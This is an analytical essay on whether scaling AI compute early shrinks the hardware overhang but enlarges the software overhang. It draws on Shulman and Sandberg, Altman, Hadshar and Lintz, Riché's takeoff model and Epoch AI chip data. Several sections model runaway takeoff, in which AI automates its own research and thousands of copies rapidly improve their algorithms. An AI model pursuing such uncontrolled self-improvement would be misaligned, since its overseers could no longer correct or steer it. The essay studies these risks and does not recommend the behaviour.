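# Does scaling AI early trade a hardware overhang for a software overhang?

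## What is the argument for scaling early, and what is the objection?

Developers can improve AI systems by using more computing hardware (compute) to train and run them, or by improving the software so that each chip achieves more. Training compute rose roughly a hundred-millionfold between 2010 and early 2024, according to Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. Companies have commercial reasons to keep buying compute, and some people argue that heavy spending now also makes AI safer. On their view, it would leave little spare hardware available when very powerful AI arrives, so further progress would have to wait for new chips. The objection is that the same spending may enlarge the jump in capabilities that comes from better software.

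### The terms

Early scaling means raising spending on AI compute sooner than it would otherwise have risen.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. It begins at the takeoff threshold, the capability level at which AI can do most AI research itself. If AI crossed that threshold in January 2030, takeoff would be fast if AI far surpassed every human scientist by the end of that year, and slow if this took until 2045. "Timelines" refers to how long it takes to reach the threshold or a milestone near it, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans.

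AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of computing hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software is ready. Suppose the first AI able to do a researcher's job needs 100 chips to run, and its owner can get a million. The owner can run 10,000 copies immediately. If the AI needs 800,000 chips, the owner can run only one copy until more chips are made. Something like an overhang also helped the World Wide Web, which spread fast because the computers and modems were already in place (Second Thoughts, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, 2026).

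Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a laboratory doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. The threefold gain from the training method is algorithmic progress (or software progress), a reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

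A software overhang is the improvement in algorithms, training methods and data that is still available, without new chips, when AI can take over AI research. In the earlier example of the owner with a million chips, if the 10,000 copies discover how to run each copy on 10 chips instead of 100, the owner could soon run 100,000 copies on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists possible sources of such gains: network architectures, training methods, data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs around a model. A software intelligence explosion would occur if each gain helped AI make the next one faster, so that AI software improved at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of hardware.

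### The 2010 argument

The argument for scaling early goes back at least to *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a 2010 conference talk by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg. The talk started from a popular forecast of human-level AI, which Sandberg restated in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). The forecast assumes that chips as powerful as a human brain will be cheap by, say, 2040, that cheap chips will lead to human-level AI within 30 years, and that human-level AI will lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI. It concludes that the explosion will come by 2070. Critics usually attack the second assumption, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to build a mind.

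Sandberg conceded to the critics that hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no matching leap in machine intelligence. He suspected that the real limit was insights that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people probably cannot do in one year what a thousand people do in ten years, and an experimenter has to wait for results before moving on.

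But the two sides of that dispute should also disagree about how the explosion goes, and this was the new part:

1. An AI's effective intelligence grows with the hardware that runs it, because more hardware allows a faster AI, a larger one, or more copies.
2. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI about as soon as they can afford a machine big enough. It takes up nearly all the compute they can pay for, few chips remain for further copies, and takeoff can go only as fast as the hardware grows.
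3. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving past that point while the researchers are stuck. When the last insight arrives, the spare hardware can run many copies at once, and takeoff is sharp.

So someone who is optimistic about software progress should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while a pessimist should expect a late and abrupt one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that takeoff would be both late and smooth.

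A simple calculation shows the size of the effect, using illustrative numbers that are not from the paper. Let *H* be the hardware a project can get and *h* the hardware one AI needs, so the project can run *N* = *H*/*h* copies. In the hardware-limited case, *H* is about equal to *h*, so *N* starts near 1. If hardware capacity doubles every two years, so does *N*. If the software arrives twenty years late, hardware has doubled ten times, and *N* on the first day is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

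This argument holds *h* fixed, which matters for the later work that built on it. Sandberg wrote that an early explosion would at first grow only as fast as Moore's law (the regular doubling of chip capacity). That is right if the first working AI is already about as efficient as such a system can be, but it probably isn't. If the software came easily, there may well be more easy software to find, and every halving of *h* doubles *N* without any new chips.

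In 2010, "early" referred to software arriving early relative to a given hardware trend, whereas early scaling changes the hardware side. Sandberg suggested removing the software limits sooner or working on emulating human brains in computers, but he did not suggest buying more chips. He also raised the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, though he doubted that anyone would want it.

### Altman's claim and the case behind it

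In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI think the safest combination of timeline and takeoff speed is a short timeline with a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to them better for coordination and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff leaves more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and to adapt.

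Altman wrote nothing more about the mechanism in the essay, and two other passages weigh against the case for scaling early. He thought that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute for new models, and he expected the last stages of the transition to go quickly even if it began slowly.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) tries to fill in the missing steps. Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the position, but they wanted to state it well enough that Altman would recognise it. Their version makes four claims: a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, jumpy one; it is more likely if timelines are short; time during takeoff is worth more than time before it; and it is possible to get through a short-timeline, slow-takeoff world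 safely.

Proponents of scaling early concede that a slow takeoff on long timelines would be better than one on short timelines, but they believe waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, for two reasons. First, coordination looks easier now, while there are few leading laboratories, all of them Western and most at least willing to talk about risk. Second, the compute overhang is plausibly lower now than it will be later, since a new chip technology or a rush of capital could suddenly increase the supply of compute. A ban on large training runs would also create an overhang, because chips would keep accumulating during the ban.

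Scaling early leaves less time before takeoff, so it helps only if the months it adds during takeoff are worth more than the months it loses. Hadshar and Lintz think they are. They argue that safety researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them, that regulators tend to act once they can see what they are regulating, and that the public could get used to AI by living with it. One commenter under the post guessed that a pause would add six months before takeoff and lose three during it. At that rate, scaling early is better only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter estimated that a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment research (the work of making AI pursue what its developers intend), which would clearly favor scaling early.

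All this assumes that scaling early lengthens takeoff. If it shortens takeoff instead, the plan loses time both before and after the threshold, and the more valuable the later months are, the stronger the case against it. Hadshar and Lintz briefly mention "other kinds of" overhang, but their reasons for linking short timelines to slow takeoff concern compute and coordination. They don't discuss how much software improvement is still to come.

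### What OpenAI has said and done since

A year after the essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Obsolete argued that more chips would add to the overhang he had said he wanted to avoid, and that even one percent of that sum would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* recounts that investors and chip manufacturers reacted to the attempt with disbelief.

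The criticism seems fair when applied to measures that increase the world's stock of chips, and weaker when applied to a company that only buys a larger share of existing chips. Chips that are in use can still be part of an overhang if their owner can divert them. For example, a data centre that serves chat users could run AI researchers instead. The criticism would therefore still apply if Altman replied that new chips would never sit idle. Fortune (2025) reported that he said at a data centre site in Texas in September 2025 that everything OpenAI was building would still not meet the demand for ChatGPT alone.

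OpenAI is still building, and plans to spend $600 billion on infrastructure through 2030, less than half of what it first promised, according to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*. The company now gives mostly commercial reasons. Altman wrote on his blog that increasing compute is "the literal key to increasing revenue". Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described hardware and software as parts of one system that improve each other, and wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that better software makes hardware more productive. That is true, and it also means that a sudden improvement in software has greater consequences when there is already a large stock of hardware.

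Altman's view of takeoff has shifted too. In a Reddit Q&A in early 2025, he said a fast takeoff had become more plausible to him than it was a couple of years before, according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*. In a February 2026 interview, he described how much OpenAI's internal models were speeding up its own research and said he expected a faster takeoff than he had originally thought, which he found "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He did not return to the compute overhang in any of these remarks.

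OpenAI has kept the other half of the 2023 strategy, gradual release. It later described its 2019 decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it pictured AGI as a sudden breakthrough. The Decoder reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed that history because he thought the staged release of GPT-2 was already an example of the gradual approach.

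### Two readings of "compute overhang"

Altman did not define the phrase, and his readers disagreed about what it meant. In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter was puzzled because developers in 2023 could still greatly increase their use of compute. If AGI came very soon, much of the available compute would be unused, and the overhang would be large. Another commenter explained the claim by imagining that everyone stopped work on AGI for ten years. Computers would improve so much that a small cluster, or even a laptop, might be enough to run it. Both were thinking of unused chips, but they reached opposite conclusions about short timelines because the first considered the chips developers could buy right away and the second considered the chips that would exist in a decade.

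The puzzled commenter then proposed a different reading, in which the overhang might be the room for better algorithms on the same chips, the gap between what the first AGI gets out of its hardware and what a more efficient design could. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction between an overhang before AGI (someone finds an algorithm that works before training runs have reached their full size) and an overhang after AGI (the first AGI has a lot of room to improve its own algorithms).

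The post reports that researchers use several definitions, and that a plurality of the friends its author asked took the phrase to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. It calls that idea useless because human-level AI would need very little hardware if the methods were good enough. It favors measuring how quickly developers could enlarge the biggest training runs. Reference pages also differ. AI Impacts' definition concerns chips, whereas LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* starts with new algorithms that use existing computing power far better than before.

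Whether shorter timelines shrink the overhang after AGI depends on why they are short, though the commenter who separated the two overhangs thought it straightforward that they do. If AGI comes early because researchers found good algorithms quickly, less may remain to be found. If it comes early because somebody bought more chips, researchers have had fewer years to improve the algorithms, so more may remain. Altman's claim could therefore be right about hardware overhang and wrong about software overhang.

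### A rejection from the other side

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the whole argument is bad. On the book's website, under the heading *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, they call racing ahead for this reason suicidal, because nobody is close to knowing how to make AI care about what its developers intend.

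Their reply on the mechanism starts with threshold effects. The step from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual up close, but by evolutionary standards it was too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needs a large part of the world's compute might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster and smarter AIs might soon follow. They see plenty of room for such improvements, because a modern data centre draws as much electricity as a small city, while a human being runs on about as much as a large light bulb.

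The 2010 argument missed that training a model can take far more hardware than running it. When training ends, the same hardware can run a great many copies at once. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) estimates millions of copies for an AGI built roughly like today's language models. If that is anywhere near right, a project that uses all its hardware for training will still have a hardware overhang when it finishes, and the gentler of Shulman and Sandberg's two scenarios becomes much less gentle.

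The light bulb comparison is weaker evidence. It shows that a far more efficient thinker is physically possible, but not how many years of research or how many experiments it would take to get there from today's software. It is also evidence about the size of the software overhang in general, not about whether early scaling makes it larger. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about efficiency and still hold that early scaling changes little, because the overhang will be enormous however much anyone spends. Their remaining argument is that meeting ever smarter AIs sooner does not teach anyone how to align them. This is an objection to Hadshar and Lintz's premise about the value of time, and it would still hold even if early scaling did slow takeoff down.

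### The objection in three versions

The objection to early scaling is narrower than this rejection. It accepts that a slow takeoff is worth having and denies that early scaling is a dependable way to get one. It comes in three versions:

- Extra chips let AI cross the takeoff threshold with cruder software, so more improvement remains for AI researchers to find on the same hardware.
- The chips that early scaling pays for are still there during takeoff, when they can run more experiments and so speed up the search for better software.
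- Some software gains appear only at large scale, so a bigger stock of chips brings within reach improvements that a smaller stock would not allow.

The version of the objection that follows most directly from the definition of effective compute is that scaling early means reaching the threshold with cruder software. Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* builds on this with a simple model in which one overhang can shrink only if another grows.

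The version about experiments concerns research compute, which is used for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. Its strength depends on how easily extra researchers, human or automated, can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, and a laboratory short of one can get by with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer limits output. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the number of experiments per researcher was at its highest since it began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The cause could be more chips or the AI agents that now handle much of the troubleshooting for its researchers, and the figure alone can't separate the two.

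The last version needs scale-dependent algorithms, which are methods whose advantage over older ones grows with the compute used. The researcher Tom Davidson raises the possibility of such algorithms for a different purpose. Davidson suggests that past growth in hardware made some discoveries easy by opening up new scales at which nobody had yet looked for algorithms, and that these easy discoveries would stop if AI had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips.

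## Does reaching a given level with more compute leave more software improvement undone?

If takeoff starts at a fixed level of effective compute, a project that reaches that level with ten times as much physical compute does so with a tenth of the software efficiency, which leaves more software improvement undone. But it also has a tenth as much room to add chips, so the jump that follows need not be larger overall.

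### The arithmetic

Let *C* be the physical compute in the training run that crosses the threshold, *S* the software efficiency compared with today's, and *T* the threshold, so that *C* × *S* = *T*. Let *K* be the compute that the existing stock of chips could supply for such a run, and *L* the best software efficiency anyone could ever reach. When takeoff starts, the hardware overhang is *K*/*C* and the software overhang is *L*/*S*. Together they allow an improvement of

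(*K*/*C*) × (*L*/*S*) = *KL*/*T*.

*C* and *S* no longer appear separately, so the product of the two overhangs depends only on the chip stock, the software limit and the threshold. The mix of chips and algorithms still determines how large each overhang is.

The following numbers are made up for illustration. The threshold is 10³⁰ operations of effective compute, and software can become at most 10⁶ times as efficient as today's. World A scales early and trains with 10²⁸ operations, so it needs software 10² times as efficient as today's. World B trains with 10²⁷ operations, so it needs software 10³ times as efficient. In both worlds, the chip stock could supply about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, about three times what World A uses.

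| | World A | World B, same chip stock | World B, later, ten times the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Software efficiency reached | 10² | 10³ | 10³ |
| Hardware left (orders of magnitude) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Software left (orders of magnitude) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total left | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

World B has to make ten times more software progress before takeoff, so it will probably get there later. If the chip stock has grown tenfold by then, World B has one order of magnitude more total room, despite having one order less in software. Early scaling therefore looks good when judged by total room but bad when judged by software room.

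Which row matters more depends on how fast a project can use up each kind of room for improvement. Developers can copy a better algorithm onto every chip they have as soon as it works, but adding chips requires contracts and often new buildings. Takeoff would be sharper if AI researchers used up four orders of magnitude of software improvement in a year than if a larger total took ten years to use.

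### Riché's model

In 2023, Riché tried to estimate the speeds of these overhangs. He had thought that early investment might soften takeoff, but afterward he believed the opposite.

Riché's model has three pools of possible improvement: investment (dollars spent on training), hardware efficiency (operations per dollar) and software efficiency (capability per operation). Capability is the sum of their logarithms, and takeoff starts when the sum reaches 36, the equivalent of 10³⁶ operations. Investment multiplied by hardware efficiency gives physical compute, so this is the same accounting with physical compute split in two.

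Before takeoff, each pool drains by about 4 percent of what is left per year, a rate Riché chose so that takeoff would begin around 2040. Once takeoff starts, the basic rate is a hundred times higher, and he divides it by a delay for each pool, such as the time needed to build a new supercomputer. He calculates the speed of takeoff by multiplying what remains in each pool by its rate and adding the results. He treats the starting speed as the maximum because the pools are fullest then.

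He then adds the training/inference asymmetry, his name for the number of copies that can run on the training hardware once training ends. It grows with investment:

1. A developer invests 100 times as much in a training run, and spends it on a model ten times larger that learns from ten times more data.
2. If training takes as long as before, the supercomputer has to be 100 times as powerful. Each copy of the larger model costs ten times as much to run, so the machine can run ten times as many copies.
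3. The copies are clones and partly duplicate each other's work, so Riché assumes that research output grows with the square root of their number. Ten times the copies do about three times the research.

The rate at which AI uses up the software pool therefore rises with the fourth root of investment.

Riché compared a baseline with a world that drains the investment pool three times faster before takeoff. The faster drain raised peak speed from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the asymmetry, and from 24 to 52 with it. Nobody should expect to see a speed of 52 orders of magnitude a year, and Riché warned that these numbers are illustrative and that only the relative increases deserve attention.

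The accounting argument explains little of the relative increases, though. Leaving more software undone raised the peak by about a tenth, while the asymmetry roughly doubled it. So on Riché's numbers, the main problem is the huge amount of compute available to run AI researchers on the day training ends, and the cruder software is a minor one. The scenario is also drastic, because under a fourth-root rule, doubling the rate takes about sixteen times the investment.

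The asymmetry depends on the assumption that training runs take a constant amount of time. A developer who trains for three times as long needs only a third as many chips for the same run, and so has only a third as many to run copies on afterwards. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, so the assumption was poor for that period. It may soon be more accurate, because Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to hit that limit around 2027.

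Riché also thought he might have greatly overstated the asymmetry, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability by using more compute on each answer, such as letting a model reason at length or organising many copies into a team. He imagines running ten AI researchers in 2029, each using a thousand times as much compute as a 2030 one would, instead of waiting until 2030 and starting with 10,000. Takeoff would be gentler at first because it would begin with so few researchers. But their need for extra compute is itself a software overhang, because if the ten find a way to do the same work without it, the same chips can run 10,000.

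Early scaling had no effect on peak speed in the case where timelines are long and training budgets would have reached their ceiling before takeoff anyway. Early spending makes budgets reach the ceiling sooner, but slower growth later offsets this, so the project crosses the threshold with the same compute and software as it otherwise would have. People get longer to study capable models, as Hadshar and Lintz wanted, without a faster takeoff. This requires that the early money either doesn't affect research on chips and algorithms, which Riché considered unrealistic, or speeds up both equally.

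He also distinguished living in a world with short timelines from making timelines shorter. If takeoff happens to come early, training runs may still be small, so few copies can run and takeoff may be relatively slow. Somebody who brings takeoff forward by paying for larger runs removes that advantage.

If a pause mostly holds back algorithms while hardware and budgets keep growing, it has the same effect as extra spending. Riché came to suspect that work on software efficiency could make takeoff slower, including work by open-source developers who can't afford large runs. By the arithmetic above, such work trades software overhang for hardware overhang, so it slows takeoff only if the hardware overhang takes longer to use than the software overhang would.

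Riché spent 33 hours on the post and wrote that it might be wrong in important ways. But when he raised investment in Davidson's larger takeoff model, peak speed moved in the same direction. He left out the time that safety researchers lose when takeoff comes sooner. A commenter added that technical limits determine the actual speed only if nobody can choose to go slower.

### The spare chips keep multiplying

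Another commenter raised an objection that favors early scaling. Riché had assumed a fixed investment pool of four orders of magnitude. The commenter argued that the model should instead use the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips, and the world's spending on those chips was doubling every couple of years. Scaling up quickly gives the stock of spare chips less time to grow. Riché called this interesting and said he would see whether he could correct the problem.

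In the notation above, *K* rises while everyone waits, and *KL*/*T* rises with it, which is why World B has more total room in the last column of the table. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) illustrates how quickly this happens. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. By the end of 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could have trained about 70 models of that size in the same time. If someone had then found an algorithm good enough to start takeoff with GPT-4's compute, that one site would have had nearly two orders of magnitude more hardware than it needed.

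Chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the stock of AI chips by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, and a more recent entry in its *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

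At a growth rate of 2.6 to 3 times a year, the stock takes 2.1 to 2.4 years to increase tenfold. If it doubled only every two years, that would take almost seven years. The commenter's point is therefore stronger now than when they made it. It is stronger still if we count how many AI agents the stock could run. According to the same entry, that capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes a year and a half.

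World B has to improve its software ten times more than World A does before takeoff. If algorithms get three times better each year, the extra improvement takes about 2.1 years, and a stock of chips that triples every year would also grow tenfold in that time. The last column of the table is therefore a fair picture, provided the stock of chips grows at the same rate whether or not anyone scales early.

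They probably wouldn't, because the money that buys a larger training run often pays for new chips as well. Suppose World A got its extra compute by having ten times as many chips made, rather than by taking a larger share of the same stock, as in the table. World A's stock is then 3 × 10²⁹ when takeoff starts. Its total is 5.5 orders of magnitude, the same as the late World B's, but World A has one more of those orders in software, so scaling early is no better on the total and still worse on software.

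More generally, early scaling shrinks the total only if it brings takeoff forward by more time than the stock would otherwise have needed to grow by the same factor. If early spending doubles the stock, and the stock would otherwise have tripled every year, takeoff has to come more than seven or eight months sooner for the total to shrink.

Recent history suggests a strong link between scaling and the chip stock. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold a year during 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplied together, these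 give the 2.5-fold growth, with spending contributing a little more than half on a logarithmic scale.

If the world had held back on AI, it would still have got much of the improvement in computing power per dollar, but spending probably would not have grown by 70 percent a year. So the commenter is right that waiting lets spare hardware accumulate, though less would accumulate than the current growth rate suggests.

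### How much of the stock do the largest runs use?

A developer can scale early without new chips only while others hold chips it could take over, and they still hold plenty. Of the chips sold by the end of 2025, probably 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of them. The five best-equipped developers together used less than half.

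A single training run uses far fewer chips than a developer has. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Amazon's Indiana campus, which houses much of Anthropic's compute, held about 500,000 H100-equivalents. A training run using the whole campus would have occupied about 3 percent of the world's working AI chips.

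Counting operations gives a similar result. Sixteen million H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about 10²⁹ operations. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, a plausible size for the largest models of early 2026, is one percent of that. The hardware overhang for training is then about two orders of magnitude, well above the half an order of magnitude in World A. No company could bring all those chips together for one run, and in a study of how far training can scale by 2030, Epoch AI assumed that a company could use only 10 to 40 percent of the supply. That leaves an overhang of 1 to 1.6 orders of magnitude. But copies of a finished model don't need to be in the same place, so the limit matters less for an owner who wants to run many AI researchers.

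Existing chips can also change hands faster than Riché assumed. He delayed the use of the investment pool by the time it takes to build a supercomputer, which is the right delay for new chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. If a company that had just automated its research could sign a few contracts like that, it could use hardware overhang nearly as fast as software overhang. Trading hardware overhang for software overhang would then be less of a loss than in Riché's model.

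Leading AI developers have less and less room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20 percent of the stock and keep outgrowing it by the same margin. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five years.

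That would bring the world close to Riché's no-effect case around 2030. Buying a larger share of chips early will change the mix of hardware and software if takeoff comes before then, but not much if it comes later, because the leading developers will have taken most of the chips whatever anyone does now. After 2030, the leaders' compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's chip production grew that fast too. Epoch AI doubts that it can unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost one percent of world output.

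### When is spare hardware an overhang?

Spare chips make a jump in capability possible only if better software makes them more useful. If chips and software were perfect substitutes, so that capability was the sum of what each contributed, a new algorithm would add the same amount however many spare chips there were, and there would be no significant overhang.

Now suppose chips and software are perfect complements, so that capability equals whichever is smaller. If both are measured in the same units and takeoff starts at a capability of 100, a project with 1,000 units of chips and 50 of software has a capability of 50, and more chips won't help. Takeoff starts when its software reaches 100. The project then has a full overhang, because further software gains can raise its capability to 1,000 without more chips.

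But the accounting argument fails in this case. World A's extra chips don't make up for the missing algorithms, so it can't cross the threshold early with cruder software. Both worlds start takeoff with the same software, and if early scaling has enlarged the chip stock, it has only added to the hardware overhang.

So the objection needs a combination of the two. Before takeoff, chips must be able to stand in for algorithms, or else early scaling doesn't leave more software undone. After takeoff, better algorithms must make the chips more productive, or else the undone software isn't worth much. Multiplying compute by software efficiency gives both, and corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. As σ falls towards zero, the first condition fails. As it rises far above 1, the second does. (This σ is for chips and software. The one for researchers and chips is separate.)

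There is some evidence that chips can't always stand in for the rest. A standard formula for how well a language model predicts text is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. A larger model shrinks the second term and leaves the third alone. A developer who has run out of good data therefore gets less and less from additional compute. Better data is one of the things that make up the software overhang, so here is a case where hardware can substitute for software only up to a point.

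A comparison from 2025 looks more favorable to the accounting argument. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but it didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. If so, Grok 4 was a small-scale World A and GPT-5 a small-scale World B, since they reached similar ability with different mixes of compute and algorithms. But the same results could also mean that most of xAI's extra compute achieved nothing. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how good Grok 4 would have been with less compute.

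### Is the threshold fixed?

The cancellation in the first formula works because *T* is the same in both worlds. This follows from a compute-centric picture of AI, set out in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* On that picture, the effective compute used to train an AI determines its capability, whether that compute came from chips or from algorithms, and a more capable AI can automate more tasks.

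The mix of compute and software could change the threshold *T* itself, because the threshold is about one job, AI research. Extra chips in a training run tend to make a model better at everything, but developers can aim new training methods at programming and experiments. World B relies on such methods, so it may automate AI research with a less powerful model overall, which would make its *T* lower. A lower threshold raises *KL*/*T* and doesn't make takeoff gentler, because AI takes over the research while more improvement of every kind is still undone.

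Two other factors lower the threshold in World A. With more chips, a project can run more AI researchers or let each one think for longer, so an AI with less training might be enough to automate the work. World A's next software improvements are also ones that World B's human researchers have already found. These are presumably easier than World B's next ones, so a weaker AI could make them.

Nobody has measured any of these effects, but they don't have to be large to matter. If the threshold is three times lower in one world than in the other, the total room for software improvement differs by half an order of magnitude, about as much as the chip stock now grows in a year.

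## How does compute speed up algorithmic research?

The threshold arithmetic treats the level of software as fixed, but researchers also use chips to develop software. They can rarely work out on paper whether a new training method will beat the old one, so they test it. With more chips, they can try more methods, test them on larger models, and sometimes get results sooner.

### What the experiments are for

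Sholto Douglas, who then worked on language models at Google DeepMind, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers have plenty of ideas and that many keep long lists of things to try. He said the hard part is testing an idea at several sizes, understanding why it failed, and choosing what to pursue with very imperfect information.

Researchers first test most ideas in a small trial. They change one thing about a training method, train a small model with and without the change, and compare the results. If a final training run takes 10²⁷ operations and a small trial takes 10²¹, the final run uses as much compute as a million trials. With ten times the compute, researchers can run ten times as many trials, but each trial is no more informative. Someone also has to think up the changes and interpret the results, unless a program tries thousands of settings and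 keeps the best.

An idea that survives goes into a scaling-law sweep. Researchers train the same design at several sizes, for example with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, plot performance against compute, and extend the line to the size of the final run, which in this example is three orders of magnitude beyond the largest test. That largest test uses nine-tenths of the sweep's compute, so a laboratory with ten times as much compute can add one more point, at 10²⁵, and extrapolate across only two orders of magnitude. The shorter extrapolation matters because, as Douglas said, nobody knows beforehand whether a trend will hold, and a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one.

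According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Before a laboratory commits months of compute to a new method, it therefore tries the method in a run not too far below full size, often called a derisking run. Small runs can also make a useful method look bad. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time, so a laboratory that could only afford such models might have dropped the idea.

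Researchers can use extra chips to make confirmation runs larger, do several at once, or finish each one sooner. With ten times the chips, a run that took fifty days might take little more than five, but the speedup is limited because each training step can't start until the previous one finishes. Finishing sooner is valuable if Sandberg was right that insights have to come one after another.

But larger final runs may also require larger confirmation runs. If a laboratory has ten times the research compute and its final runs are ten times as large, it can do the same number of runs at a tenth of full size as before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it is unclear whether research needs more compute as training runs grow.

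### How laboratories divide their compute

OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of it went to research and development and the rest to serving users. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released, of which GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive, cost only about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total.

These figures are rough. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The documents listed $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on these details. Even if Epoch AI's high estimates for the size, length and hourly price of GPT-4.5's final run were all correct, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of spending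 on R&D compute.

Two much smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public to estimate that final runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. They expected developers behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because these developers can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

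Research accounts for less than nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute, because the compute not used for final training runs also includes generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu add that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent.

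More recent figures separate R&D from serving customers, but they don't separate experiments from final training runs. OpenAI expected its spending on R&D compute to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, though serving users took up a growing share of its compute spending. At Anthropic, the R&D share has grown instead. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute, of which at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds, went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A year earlier, that share was about half, and the amount was about a fifth as large.

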